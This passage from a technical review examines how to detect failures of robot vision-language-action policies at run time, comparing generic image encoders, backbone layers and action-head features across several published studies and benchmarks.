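The full monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the image score and an action score are both high. The action score is the entropy of many action chunks sampled for the same observation, which measures how widely they scatter over distinct options. By itself, it caught 92% of failures with false alarms on 44% of successes. Adding the image condition cut false alarms to 35% of successes without changing the detection rate, so the image features contributed something that the sampled actions lacked.

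### Finding similar images under a new background

Generic features look stronger in *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025), which uses them to help a policy act rather than to raise alarms. When a scene looks unfamiliar, the system finds similar images in the training data and gives the policy the average of their features in place of the current ones. The paper compares two ways of measuring similarity, in DINOv2's feature space and in the policy's own, on a real robot arm with ten rollouts per condition.

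In one task, the robot had to drop a pen or marker into a mug. With a black cloth over the table, the unaided policy failed completely. A version in which a person described which objects corresponded succeeded in 90% of rollouts, and retrieval with DINOv2 features did about as well. Retrieval with the policy's own features did worse. In the other task, sweeping rubbish to one of two places, retrieval with either kind of features worked despite the cloth.

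New objects were much harder. In the sweeping task, DINOv2 retrieval succeeded in 37% of rollouts and policy-feature retrieval in 33%, a difference of one rollout in 30. Neither succeeded in any rollout of the mug task. DINOv2 matched a napkin to crumpled paper, which happened to be right, but failed on crisps and drawing pins, whose appearance did not reliably indicate which way the robot should sweep.

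Good retrieval under a new background does not imply few false alarms. Retrieval needs only the order of the distances, while an alarm depends on their size. Suppose the cloth shifts a feature $f$ by a vector $\delta$ at right angles to all the differences $f-f_i$ between it and the training features. Then for every training feature $f_i$,

$$\lVert f+\delta-f_i\rVert^2 = \lVert f-f_i\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

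The nearest training images stay the same, so retrieval is unaffected. But the squared distance to each of them rises by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which may be enough to push a nearest-neighbour score over its threshold in every rollout. Gupta and colleagues did not measure alarm rates with DINOv2, so their result supports using DINOv2 to match scenes but does not establish its false-alarm rate.

### Training a classifier on generic features

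A monitor trained on failed rollouts can learn which parts of a generic feature matter and ignore the rest. The best evidence for this approach on current policies comes from *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026). Its image-based detector feeds the patch vectors of a frozen DINOv2 into a small attention network, which condenses them into 32 vectors, averages these and outputs a failure score. *ReAP* compares this detector with the two-layer probe from *SAFE*, which reads the policy's late internal features. In the table, Fast-WAM is a policy from the world-action model family, and RoboTwin is a simulator for two-armed robots. Lower detection times are better, and a missed failure counts as 1.

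| Policy and benchmark | DINOv2 detector: balanced accuracy | Policy-feature probe: balanced accuracy | DINOv2 detector: detection time | Policy-feature probe: detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.744 | 0.687 | 0.450 | 0.641 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.466 | 0.378 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.795 | 0.668 | 0.356 | 0.605 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.752 | 0.559 | 0.675 | 0.719 |

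The detector built on DINOv2, a generic encoder, outperformed the probe on three of the four policies, which is evidence against the belief that task-trained features track failure better. But the detector also has a learned attention network that selects among patches, while the probe receives one averaged vector. When Liu and colleagues removed the attention network and averaged the DINOv2 patches, time-weighted accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.671 to 0.635. The probe scored 0.622, so most of the detector's lead on OpenVLA came from the attention network rather than DINOv2 itself.

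The training labels matter even more. For the main results, both monitors were trained on a target that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over each failed rollout. When the target was instead 1 at every step of a failed rollout, the ranking on OpenVLA reversed, with the probe's balanced accuracy rising to 0.797 and the DINOv2 detector's falling to 0.669. But the probe's alarms came very late, on average 92.5% of the way through the rollout, so its time-weighted accuracy dropped to 0.498. A builder who only wants to know whether a rollout failed could reasonably prefer the policy's features here, while one who wants time to intervene could prefer DINOv2.

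The choice among generic encoders made little difference. On OpenVLA, the detector's time-weighted accuracy averaged 0.654 with CLIP and between 0.657 and 0.672 with three sizes of DINOv2. The smallest DINOv2 had the highest average, but the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.013 to 0.026, too large to rank the encoders. RoboMeter, a much larger external model that estimates task progress from video, did not help either, though Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same rollouts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.739 on OpenVLA and 0.831 on π0, slightly below the DINOv2 detector on both. It took 109 milliseconds per score, compared with 10 for the detector.

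*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large gain from DINOv2, on a different problem. Its system samples several candidate action chunks, selects one, and either executes it or abstains. A small network predicts whether the chosen chunk will cause a safety violation, which nearly always means pressing much harder than in the expert demonstrations. Singh and colleagues repeated training and calibration on many random splits of their data and counted the splits in which at most 5% of the executed chunks caused violations. The system met this limit in 62% of splits when it used a coarse 8-by-8 colour summary of the camera image. Adding the identity of the task lowered the share to 55.5%, and adding DINOv2 features raised it to 86%.

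These percentages are not detection rates, and the last step changed more than one thing. Of the final network's 965 inputs, 960 are DINOv2 features, robot state, actions and task identity, and the other five are single auxiliary numbers, so the colour summaries cannot be among them. DINOv2 therefore seems to have replaced them, in which case the jump from 55.5% to 86% measures its advantage over a tiny thumbnail. The study's policy-based signals were the policy's confidence and the disagreement among its candidates, and no version of the network used the policy's internal features. The result supports the claim that semantic image features help on the difficult tasks, as AUROC rose by 0.12 for handling ketchup, 0.13 for tomato sauce and 0.08 for milk.

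An external encoder can serve any policy without modification, but the classifier on top of it may still depend on the policy whose failures it learned from. Singh and colleagues' network, trained on OpenVLA-OFT, met the limit in only 42% of splits when moved to π0-FAST, compared with 84% after retraining. The complete monitor in *ReAP*, which also uses the proposed actions, transferred better. After training on OpenVLA, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.818 on π0, compared with 0.865 for a monitor trained on π0 itself. After training on π0, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.676 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.770 for a monitor trained on OpenVLA.

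These experiments don't compare OpenVLA's adapted DINOv2 with the public version on the same rollouts and with the same classifier, which would best isolate the effect of robot training. The policy features in *ReAP* come from much later in the network, where the instruction and the action have also influenced them. The experiments also don't test DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, or SigLIP as a separate encoder for alarms.

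### Whether the failure has to be visible first

An image-based score should in principle flag a bad action later than a score that includes the planned action, because the action changes the image only after the robot starts to carry it out. *ReAP* allows a fairly direct test of this because it has both an image-based detector and a predictor. The predictor takes the detector's features and the next proposed actions, estimates the features after those actions, and scores the estimate with the detector's classifier. It looks one action ahead for OpenVLA and ten for the other policies.

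Liu and colleagues counted the alarms from each part in one training run, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 15% for each:

| Alarm from | OpenVLA: failures | OpenVLA: successes | π0: failures | π0: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Image-based detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Action-based predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

On OpenVLA, the image-based detector caught 45 of 75 failures and the predictor caught 58, with about the same number of false alarms. On π0, the detector caught 47 of 60 and the predictor caught 42. Information about the action therefore helped only on OpenVLA, even though the predictor predicted further ahead on π0.

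The predictor uses the action. When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed action on OpenVLA with one from another rollout of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. But its alarms were only slightly earlier than the detector's, with a mean detection time of 0.406 against 0.450 on OpenVLA and 0.461 against 0.466 on π0. Some of the OpenVLA difference comes from the predictor catching more failures, since each missed failure counts as a detection time of 1.

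In some rollouts, images were not enough to detect the failure. In one, the gripper hovered beside an alarm clock without pressing the button, and only the predictor raised an alarm. The detector takes one moment at a time, and a single frame of a gripper next to a clock looks much like one from just before a successful press, so the detector cannot directly detect that the robot has stalled. In another rollout, the gripper rotated too far during a grasp, and again only the predictor raised an alarm. Only the detector raised an alarm when an object had tipped over or an insertion had visibly failed.

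The averages do not rule out that image features can signal a failure before it is visible. Using approximate failure times from a vision-language model, Liu and colleagues found that the combined monitor raised alarms before the failure, by 8% of the rollout on OpenVLA and 4.5% on π0, but they do not report this figure for the detector alone. Early alarms could also come from recognising a difficult scene. Timing also depends heavily on choices other than the encoder. With the same DINOv2 features on OpenVLA, changing the training labels moved the detector's mean detection time from 0.450 to 0.946, and changing the threshold rule moved it between 0.15 and 0.98.

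### Adapting an external model to recognise failure

A builder can also retrain part of the external model. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) does this with PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The model receives the instruction and several frames of a rollout, tiled into one picture, and judges whether the robot carried out the instruction. The failures in the training data are successful demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction, such as a video of a robot rotating a block to the right with an instruction to rotate it to the left. No monitor could recognise these failures from the images alone, because the same video counts as a success under its original instruction.

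Before any adaptation, the model was right 47% of the time with one camera view and 53% with two, which is about chance. Fine-tuning raised this to 86% and 82%. Grislain and colleagues then added small classifiers at three depths of the language model and let them vote with the model's own answer, which brought accuracy to 91% and 88%. Their precision and recall figures imply the following rates for one camera view:

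| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 34% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned | 86% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned, with classifiers at three depths | 87% | 6% |

The image encoder, a SigLIP network, stayed frozen during fine-tuning, which changed only the projector behind it and small additions to the language model's layers. The generic image features must therefore have already contained the necessary evidence, and the original model lacked a way to relate it to the instruction.

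The extra classifiers helped mainly by removing false alarms. The model's own answer counts for two votes and each classifier's for one, so the classifiers can overturn the model only when all three disagree with it. Judging from the reported figures, the test set had 203 examples and the vote corrected a net 10 of them. Grislain and colleagues attribute the gain to placing the classifiers at different depths, but they did not test three classifiers at the same depth, so it could also come from the additional training or from voting.

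The adapted model caught 89% of 400 failures in a different simulator, most of them physical mistakes such as a slipping grasp. That test had no successful rollouts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, but the results on real video suggest it could have been high. On real video, with one camera view and training only in simulation, the model caught 83% of mismatches but also raised false alarms on 71% of successes. Retraining only the small classifiers on real video lowered the false-alarm rate to 37% and the detection rate to 79%.

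## Choosing a layer in the language-model backbone

In OpenVLA, features from late backbone layers detect failure somewhat better than features from early ones, but from about layer 20 of 32 onwards, depth makes little difference. This finding comes from one full layer sweep of one policy on one benchmark. Most people who build monitors on a backbone report results for only one layer, which shows that the layer is usable but not whether another would work better.

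### What depth can add

A transformer layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the next layer computes an update $u^{(\ell+1)}$ from this token and the tokens it attends to:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell+1)}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A single update usually changes the sum only a little, so neighbouring layers have similar features, and monitors that read them should perform similarly.

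Depth also has a limit. Write $H^{(\ell)}$ for all the token vectors at layer $\ell$ taken together, and $Y$ for the outcome of the rollout. Within one pass through the network, $H^{(\ell+1)}$ is a fixed function of $H^{(\ell)}$, so

$$I(H^{(\ell+1)};Y)\le I(H^{(\ell)};Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Over all tokens, then, a deeper layer cannot contain more evidence of failure than a shallower one. It can still be the better place to read. A monitor usually reads one vector or an average of a few, and attention can move evidence into those vectors from other tokens. The layers may also rearrange the evidence into a form that a simple score can use. Whether this happens for failure, and at what depth, is an empirical matter.

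### A detector on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers

Park and colleagues trained a separate detector on each layer of OpenVLA, numbered 0 to 31. They used LIBERO-10, the ten longest tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, on which the policy succeeded about half the time. At each step they averaged a layer's vectors over the seven action dimensions, then averaged the result over four consecutive steps. Each detector was an LSTM, a small recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, and it output a score between 0 and 1.

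They trained it with labels for whole rollouts only. For a failed rollout $f$ and a successful one $g$, the main term of the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{f}+\max_t s_t^{g}\big)$$

where $m$ is a margin. The term shrinks as the failure's highest score rises above the success's highest score. Nothing in it specifies which step should score highest, so a detector on layer 5 and one on layer 25 can respond to different moments. A second term pushes the scores after the sharpest rise in a failed rollout above the scores before it.

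No single layer was clearly the best. Layers 20 to 31 generally gave higher and steadier balanced accuracy than the early layers, and the good layers were within about 3 points of each other. Averaging over all 32 layers did at least as well as the best single layer, with 85.2% on seen tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones.

Those two averages have standard deviations of 5.1 and 3.6 points over three random splits of the tasks, so the sweep is too small to rank the good layers. The finding that early layers do worse is more believable, because a trend across many layers is less likely to arise by chance than a single peak. However, the twelve late layers are similar to each other, so their results count as fewer than twelve independent confirmations.

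Other choices mattered much more on the same policy and tasks. Labeling every step of a failed rollout "failure", instead of letting the detector find the important steps, lowered performance by 19.4 points. Replacing the LSTM with a network that has no memory lowered it by about 8 points.

Two features of the experiment could have flattened the curve. Park and colleagues list one set of tuned settings for OpenVLA, not one per layer, and they probably chose it using the average over layers, which would put single layers at a slight disadvantage. Rollout length also indicates the outcome in LIBERO, which could have helped the detectors on every layer. The timing of the alarms suggests that this was not the main effect. With averaged features, the first alarm in a detected failure came before the marked start of the failure, by an average of 4% of the rollout on seen tasks and 2% on unseen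 ones, so the detector was not responding only to long rollouts.

Park and colleagues took their features for the flow-matching policies π0 and π0.5 from the action head, so their sweep does not cover those models' backbones.

### The case for the last layer

The main evidence for reading the last layer comes from *SAFE*. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, that layer belongs to the language-model backbone. The table gives AUROCs on LIBERO-10 for several scores. The last row uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its action tokens, and all the other rows use the same last-layer vectors.

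| Score | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, unseen tasks | π0-FAST, seen tasks | π0-FAST, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| LSTM probe | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Best of four token-confidence scores | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

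The last row is evidence against the concern that the last layer keeps only what the next action needs. On OpenVLA, the token probabilities detect failure barely better than chance, while a probe on the vectors that produce them reaches 0.73. The vectors must therefore contain evidence of failure beyond the policy's confidence in its action.

"The last layer" also needs a more exact definition than it usually gets. Before turning the final vector into token probabilities, language models like these rescale it:

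$$\tilde h_i = \frac{g_i\,h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and the $g_i$ are learned constants. The division removes the vector's length. Gu and colleagues tried π0-FAST's features both before and after this step and used the rescaled version on their real robot. The choice could affect a distance score considerably. Cosine distance ignores length, and on OpenVLA's unseen tasks it did much better than Euclidean distance (0.69 against 0.55), possibly because vector length differs between tasks for reasons unrelated to failure. The two distances were about equal on π0-FAST, though, and each figure averages only three splits.

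On the real robot, no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The policy was again π0-FAST and the features again came from the last layer, so depth can't explain the drop from 0.80–0.84 in simulation. Gu and colleagues plotted the feature vectors in two dimensions. In simulation, most π0-FAST failures were of one kind, in which its actions became unstable and the arm moved out of the camera's view. The vectors from these failures fell in one region, whatever the task. On the real robot, the vectors from successes and failures overlapped, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a more varied set of tasks whose failures had little in common. A layer's AUROC in one simulator is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a robot that fails in many ways.

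Gu and colleagues list using only the last layer as a limitation. They compared ways of combining tokens but did not test earlier layers, so their results support using the last layer but don't show that it is the best one.

### The case for a middle layer

The highest figure for a single backbone layer comes from Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%. At each step, as the model produced its last action token, they recorded a vector from inside one layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after attention.

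They fitted two simple monitors. The first projects the vector onto the direction from the average successful rollout to the average failed one. The second, a logistic probe, learns a weight for each entry of the vector. The table shows how well each monitor identified the steps shortly before a failure. The second figure in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Monitor | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
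|---|---|---|---|
| Mean direction | 0.666 / 0.062 | 0.585 / 0.035 | 0.654 / 0.057 |
| Logistic probe | 0.952 / 0.229 | 0.801 / 0.092 | 0.972 / 0.352 |

Mahato and Ren's AUROC of 0.972 isn't comparable with the much lower AUROCs in *SAFE*, because they computed it only on failed rollouts. They counted a step as positive if it fell within the 15 steps up to the logged failure, so the AUROC is the probability that a positive step scores higher than a negative one. It measures how well the monitor detects that a failure is near in a rollout that will fail, not how well it distinguishes failed rollouts from successful ones.

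One advantage of the design is that every image in the test has the black rectangle, so a probe cannot score well merely by detecting it. But a probe could still score very well by tracking progress through the task or elapsed time. Mahato and Ren logged the failure at the time limit when none of the rules for a dropped object, a wrong object or a stalled movement applied, so the positive steps in those rollouts are the last ones.

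The precision-recall area is lower because positive steps are rare. If a failed rollout lasts 520 steps, 16 of them are positive, or about 3%. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the positive steps and 5% of the others. Its precision is

$$\frac{0.03\times0.80}{0.03\times0.80+0.97\times0.05}\approx 0.33$$

so two in three flagged steps are wrong even though both rates look good. An area of 0.352 is more than ten times the chance level, but a robot that stopped at every flagged step would stop too often.

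Mahato and Ren also fitted and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so a probe with thousands of weights could have learned what each rollout looks like shortly before it fails. They then tested the layer-16 logistic probe, without refitting it, on camera jitter, which shifts the image. Its AUROC fell to 0.689, while that of the mean direction, a much cruder monitor, fell only from 0.654 to 0.635. Most of the probe's lead therefore disappeared when the disturbance changed, even though the starting positions stayed the same.

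The layer-16 probe produced 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed rollout when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of step scores from undisturbed runs. This is partly because about one step in twenty will exceed such a threshold however good the features are. Some of those rollouts also failed, so not every warning was false.

The results from these three layers are weak evidence about the effect of depth. Mahato and Ren state that they had no documented rule for choosing the layers, and that testing three of 32 cannot identify the best. Their software recorded one layer at a time, so each layer's figures come from separate runs. The AUROC falls by 0.15 between layers 8 and 10 and then recovers by layer 16, which is a strange pattern for a real effect of depth. However, the feed-forward vectors are not part of the running sum, so they can differ more between neighbouring layers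 than the features in Park and colleagues' sweep. The policy failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with normal images but in none of 100 with altered colours, which also suggests that the runs may have differed in unintended ways.

### How much layer 0 can detect

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) took features from layer 0 of OpenVLA and averaged them over the image tokens. These tokens come before the instruction, so the features contain nothing from it and are close to those of the visual encoder. Rogers and colleagues then averaged the features over the last 40 steps and trained a separate logistic classifier for each time step to predict the outcome. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which represents each feature vector using 64 of 2,048 learned directions.

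The AUROC over all steps of 95 held-out rollouts was 0.80 with the raw features and 0.81 with the sparse ones. Both numbers overstate what layer 0 contributes, because most rollouts that reach the late steps are failures, so the classifiers for those steps can predict failure without using the image. The AUROC was lower within shorter periods, at 0.68 for the first 80 steps and 0.75 for steps 240 to 319.

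Even these figures need to be compared with a baseline, because OpenVLA's success rate in this experiment ranged from 12% on a task with two moka pots to 80% on one with a book. Ranking all 500 rollouts only by their task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.70. Any layer that reveals which task the robot is doing, as the image tokens surely do, can therefore match the early result without any evidence about the current attempt.

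Only Rogers and colleagues, among the work covered in this section, estimated when a failing rollout could no longer be recovered. They restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts and ran the policy four more times from each. After the estimated point of no return, practically none of these continuations succeeded. On steps before that point, the AUROC was 0.65 for raw features and 0.71 for sparse ones. The 95% intervals (0.57 to 0.74 and 0.62 to 0.79) overlap heavily, and both include 0.70, the AUROC that task identity alone would give.

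At a threshold of 0.7 on the predicted failure probability, the sparse monitor flagged 55% of failures before the point of no return, typically 160 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 25% of successes. At 0.9 these rates fell to 33% and 14%. The monitor is usable for some purposes, but it may largely be predicting which tasks are difficult. The experiment did not include a later layer, so it did not measure how much the rest of the backbone would add.

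### New tasks and changed scenes

A layer that separates failures well on familiar tasks may not do so on unfamiliar ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues tested this on π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). They read layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in GR00T. For each model, they separately averaged the tokens from the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joined the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers.

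In π0.5, layer 18 is the last layer of the backbone, and the action expert does not use its output. Features from this layer can still help detect failure because they are computed from the images and instruction given to the policy.

Podolinsky and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came at or before its marked start. They plotted this early detection rate against the false-alarm rate, took the area up to 40% false alarms, and divided it by 0.4 so that a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random from the first step would score 20. Their probe is an LSTM trained only on the part of each failed rollout before the failure begins. The table compares it with the LSTM probe from *SAFE* and a Mahalanobis distance. Each cell gives the score for seen tasks, then unseen tasks. The team used GR00T on LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO.

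| Setting | Their probe | *SAFE*'s LSTM probe | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
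| Real robot, GR00T | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

All three monitors use the same vector, so the differences across a row come from the score and its training. The Mahalanobis distance is often the best on seen tasks, but it falls below the random monitor on unseen skills, presumably because everything about a new skill is far from the training data. On the real robot, none of the three does much better than random on a new task. Comparing layers only on seen tasks could easily favour a layer that is good at recognising those tasks.

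Podolinsky and colleagues say that they did not study the choice of layer systematically, and they plan to add more layers to their published data. Their work is more informative about thresholds. They set one that limits false alarms and also guarantees a minimum rate of early detection, which an ordinary conformal threshold cannot do. This takes failed rollouts as well as successful ones. Suppose that at some threshold, $k_s$ of $n_s$ calibration successes trigger an alarm, and $k_f$ of $n_f$ calibration failures get no alarm in time. To test a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and an early-detection target $\beta$, the method computes

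$$p=\max\big\{P(\mathrm{Bin}(n_s,\alpha)\le k_s),\;P(\mathrm{Bin}(n_f,1-\beta)\le k_f)\big\}$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,q)$ is the number of events in $n$ trials that each have probability $q$. It accepts the threshold if $p$ is small enough, after a correction for testing many thresholds. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

The method returned no threshold in four to seven of 14 runs on LIBERO-X, depending on the target. When it did return one, both rates held on seen tasks every time. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for an ordinary conformal threshold. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because it excludes the runs in which the method could not certify a threshold. The method also used 92 to 120 failures per calibration set, which would be hard to collect on a real robot.

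Changed scenes cause similar trouble. In Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, the probe reads what they call the "pre-final-layer" hidden state, and the experiments change the rollouts used for training and calibration. The extra rollouts have distracting objects in the scene or reworded instructions. The policy runs again under each change, so its actions and features can change too. The table gives the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate in new conditions:

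| Where the extra rollouts went | OpenVLA, simulation | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original *SAFE*) | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.67 |

These areas are not comparable with the AUROCs in *SAFE*. Rajaprakash and colleagues built each curve from nine conformal thresholds, so it may not cover all false-alarm rates, and a monitor that always raises an alarm gets 0 instead of 0.5. The rise from 0.59 to 0.68 reflects better-placed thresholds, because adding rollouts to calibration alone leaves the probe unchanged. On OpenVLA, the F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) rose only from 0.859 to 0.873, and always raising an alarm would score 0.831. Still, the monitor improved in new conditions with no change of layer. These experiments do not address whether some layers suffer less from new conditions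 than others.

### Choosing a layer on a limited budget

Since the good layers differ so little, a builder with a hundred or so rollouts should look for a layer that is clearly not bad, and spend most of the effort elsewhere. For a model like OpenVLA, the following procedure is cheap:

1. Record every layer during the same rollouts. One vector of 4,096 numbers from each of 32 layers takes about 260 kilobytes per step at two bytes per number. A 520-step rollout takes 136 megabytes, and 100 of them take under 14 gigabytes.
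2. Settle on the token first, and use the same one at every layer. In OpenVLA the action tokens are the natural choice, because they can attend to both the image and the instruction.
3. Compare three or four widely spaced layers, for example 8, 16, 24 and 31, instead of all 32.
4. Name a default before looking at any results. Either layer 24 or the last layer is reasonable. Layer 24 is in the range that did well in Park and colleagues' sweep, and the last layer has the most published results behind it.
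5. Hold out whole tasks, compute the AUROC within each one over equal lengths of time, and average.
6. Switch away from the default only if another layer beats it by at least two standard errors on the same rollouts.

The last step will usually leave the default layer in place. With 50 failures and 50 successes, a true AUROC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the difference between two layers has a standard error of about 0.02. Only a gap of 0.04 or more would therefore justify a switch, and detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 400 rollouts, or more when tasks differ. An early layer might be clearly worse than the default, but two late layers probably won't differ by enough to justify switching.

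For other backbones, the builder can try the same relative depths, such as layers 5, 9, 14 and 18 of π0.5's 18 layers, but this extrapolates from OpenVLA. There is more reason to test a middle layer in π0.5, because its action expert draws on every layer of the backbone. Leftover rollouts are better used to cover varied failures and build a separate calibration set than to search the layers more finely.

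## Reading features from the action head

Features from the end of the action head detect many failures well, and a distance score computed on them needs no failed rollouts. However, they do not clearly outperform backbone features. In the most direct comparison, on π0.5, the two scored almost equally in simulation, and backbone features scored higher in a small test on a real robot.

### What the last vectors contain

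The vectors at the end of an action expert can reflect the images, the instruction, the robot's state and the planned action. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a final map turns each action token's last vector into a velocity.

In the two policies that Seligmann and colleagues monitor, the final map is linear. For action token $k$ with feature $f_k$, it computes

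$$v_k = W f_k + b$$

The feature has 1,024 numbers, while an action on their real robot has 8. Those 8 numbers depend on at most 8 directions in the feature space, so changing the feature along the other 1,016 doesn't affect the output for that token. Seligmann and colleagues point out that the vectors accumulate values from every layer and that the final map learns to discard what the action doesn't need. A distance score can use the discarded information, so it can flag an unfamiliar situation while the actions still look normal. But some of that information may be unrelated to failure.

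How much of a plan the vectors contain depends on the flow step. At the first step the chunk in the input is pure noise $A^0$, which is independent of the demonstrated chunk $A$. Since training pushes the velocity towards $A-A^0$, the best possible output at this step is

$$v(A^0,o,0)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid o]-A^0$$

where $\mathbb{E}[A\mid o]$ is the average demonstrated chunk for the observation $o$. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average runs straight into it, and the output at this step does not show which side the robot will choose. This is the step that Seligmann and colleagues read, with the noise held fixed. By the last step the input is nearly the finished chunk. On a real robot running π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57–59% of the variance in the action expert's features at that step merely copied the action.

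Earlier features can also contain the plan and the robot's state. In the same robot experiments, a linear probe on π0.5's backbone predicted the next action with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, before the action expert had run. π0.5's backbone also receives the joint readings as text, but even images can reveal a lot about the arm's position. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the robot-state input from a policy that generates actions in a single step. On recorded LIBERO demonstrations, the policy's predictions stayed as accurate as before, because the fixed scenes make the arm's state easy to estimate from the camera. When the policy controlled the robot, its success rate was only 18% on one group of tasks and 2% on the longest ones, mostly because it failed to grasp. The images therefore allowed a rough estimate of the state but not precise control. A monitor that must detect a gripper closing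 a centimetre too early may benefit from the real joint readings, which in many policies enter only at the action head.

### Distance from the fine-tuning data

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and X-VLA on 100 demonstrations for each of six real-robot tasks. They then passed the demonstrations through each model once more to fit the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. During a rollout, the score is the largest squared distance among the action tokens. Fitting the distance for one task took a little over an hour on a consumer graphics card, nearly all of it spent computing features. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which someone who downloads a finished policy may not have.

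The full monitor adds a second score, action consistency, which uses no internal features. It measures how much each new action chunk disagrees with the unexecuted part of the previous one. Computing both scores adds 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each score on five of the tasks. An uninformative score would have an area equal to the failure rate.

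| Task | X-VLA: failure rate | X-VLA: feature distance | X-VLA: action consistency | π0.5: failure rate | π0.5: feature distance | π0.5: action consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 54% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 44% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Drawer | 29% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 28% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stack T | 79% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 68% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 66% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 36% | 0.77 | 0.85 |

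On the sixth task, Cups, the areas on X-VLA were 0.78 for the feature distance and 0.97 for action consistency. The π0.5 figures for Cups are unreliable.

On X-VLA, the distance detects failures very well, and it does more than recognise changed setups. In Drawer, the robot opens a drawer, puts all the red cubes inside and closes it. X-VLA failed in about 25 of 87 rollouts, and 38 of the 87 had more cubes than in training or cubes of other colours. Even if every failure happened in these changed setups, a score that only detected the setup would have a precision of at most 25 in 38, or 66%. The distance had an area of 0.90, so it must also have separated failures from successes among rollouts with the same kind of setup. π0.5 failed in about 34 of 121 Drawer rollouts, and 41 of the 121 had a changed setup. Detecting the setup alone could give a precision of up to 83%, so the area of only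 0.69 doesn't show whether the distance did more than that on π0.5.

Action consistency did at least as well as the feature distance in most of the ten comparisons in the table, so features are not always worth the extra access to the policy. They help most in Drawer, where the feature distance did better on both policies. The distance tends to raise alarms earlier because it needs no smoothing over time, whereas action consistency raises an alarm only after the disagreement persists. For π0.5 on Stack T, both scores had an area of 0.95, but the area under the penalized detection time curve (lower is better) was 0.10 for the distance and 0.12 for action consistency.

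The full monitor raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold. This helps on tasks where one score detects failures poorly, but the weaker score can also make the monitor perform worse than the stronger score alone. On π0.5, the full monitor's area was 0.81 for Blocks and 0.74 for Kitchen, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 for action consistency alone.

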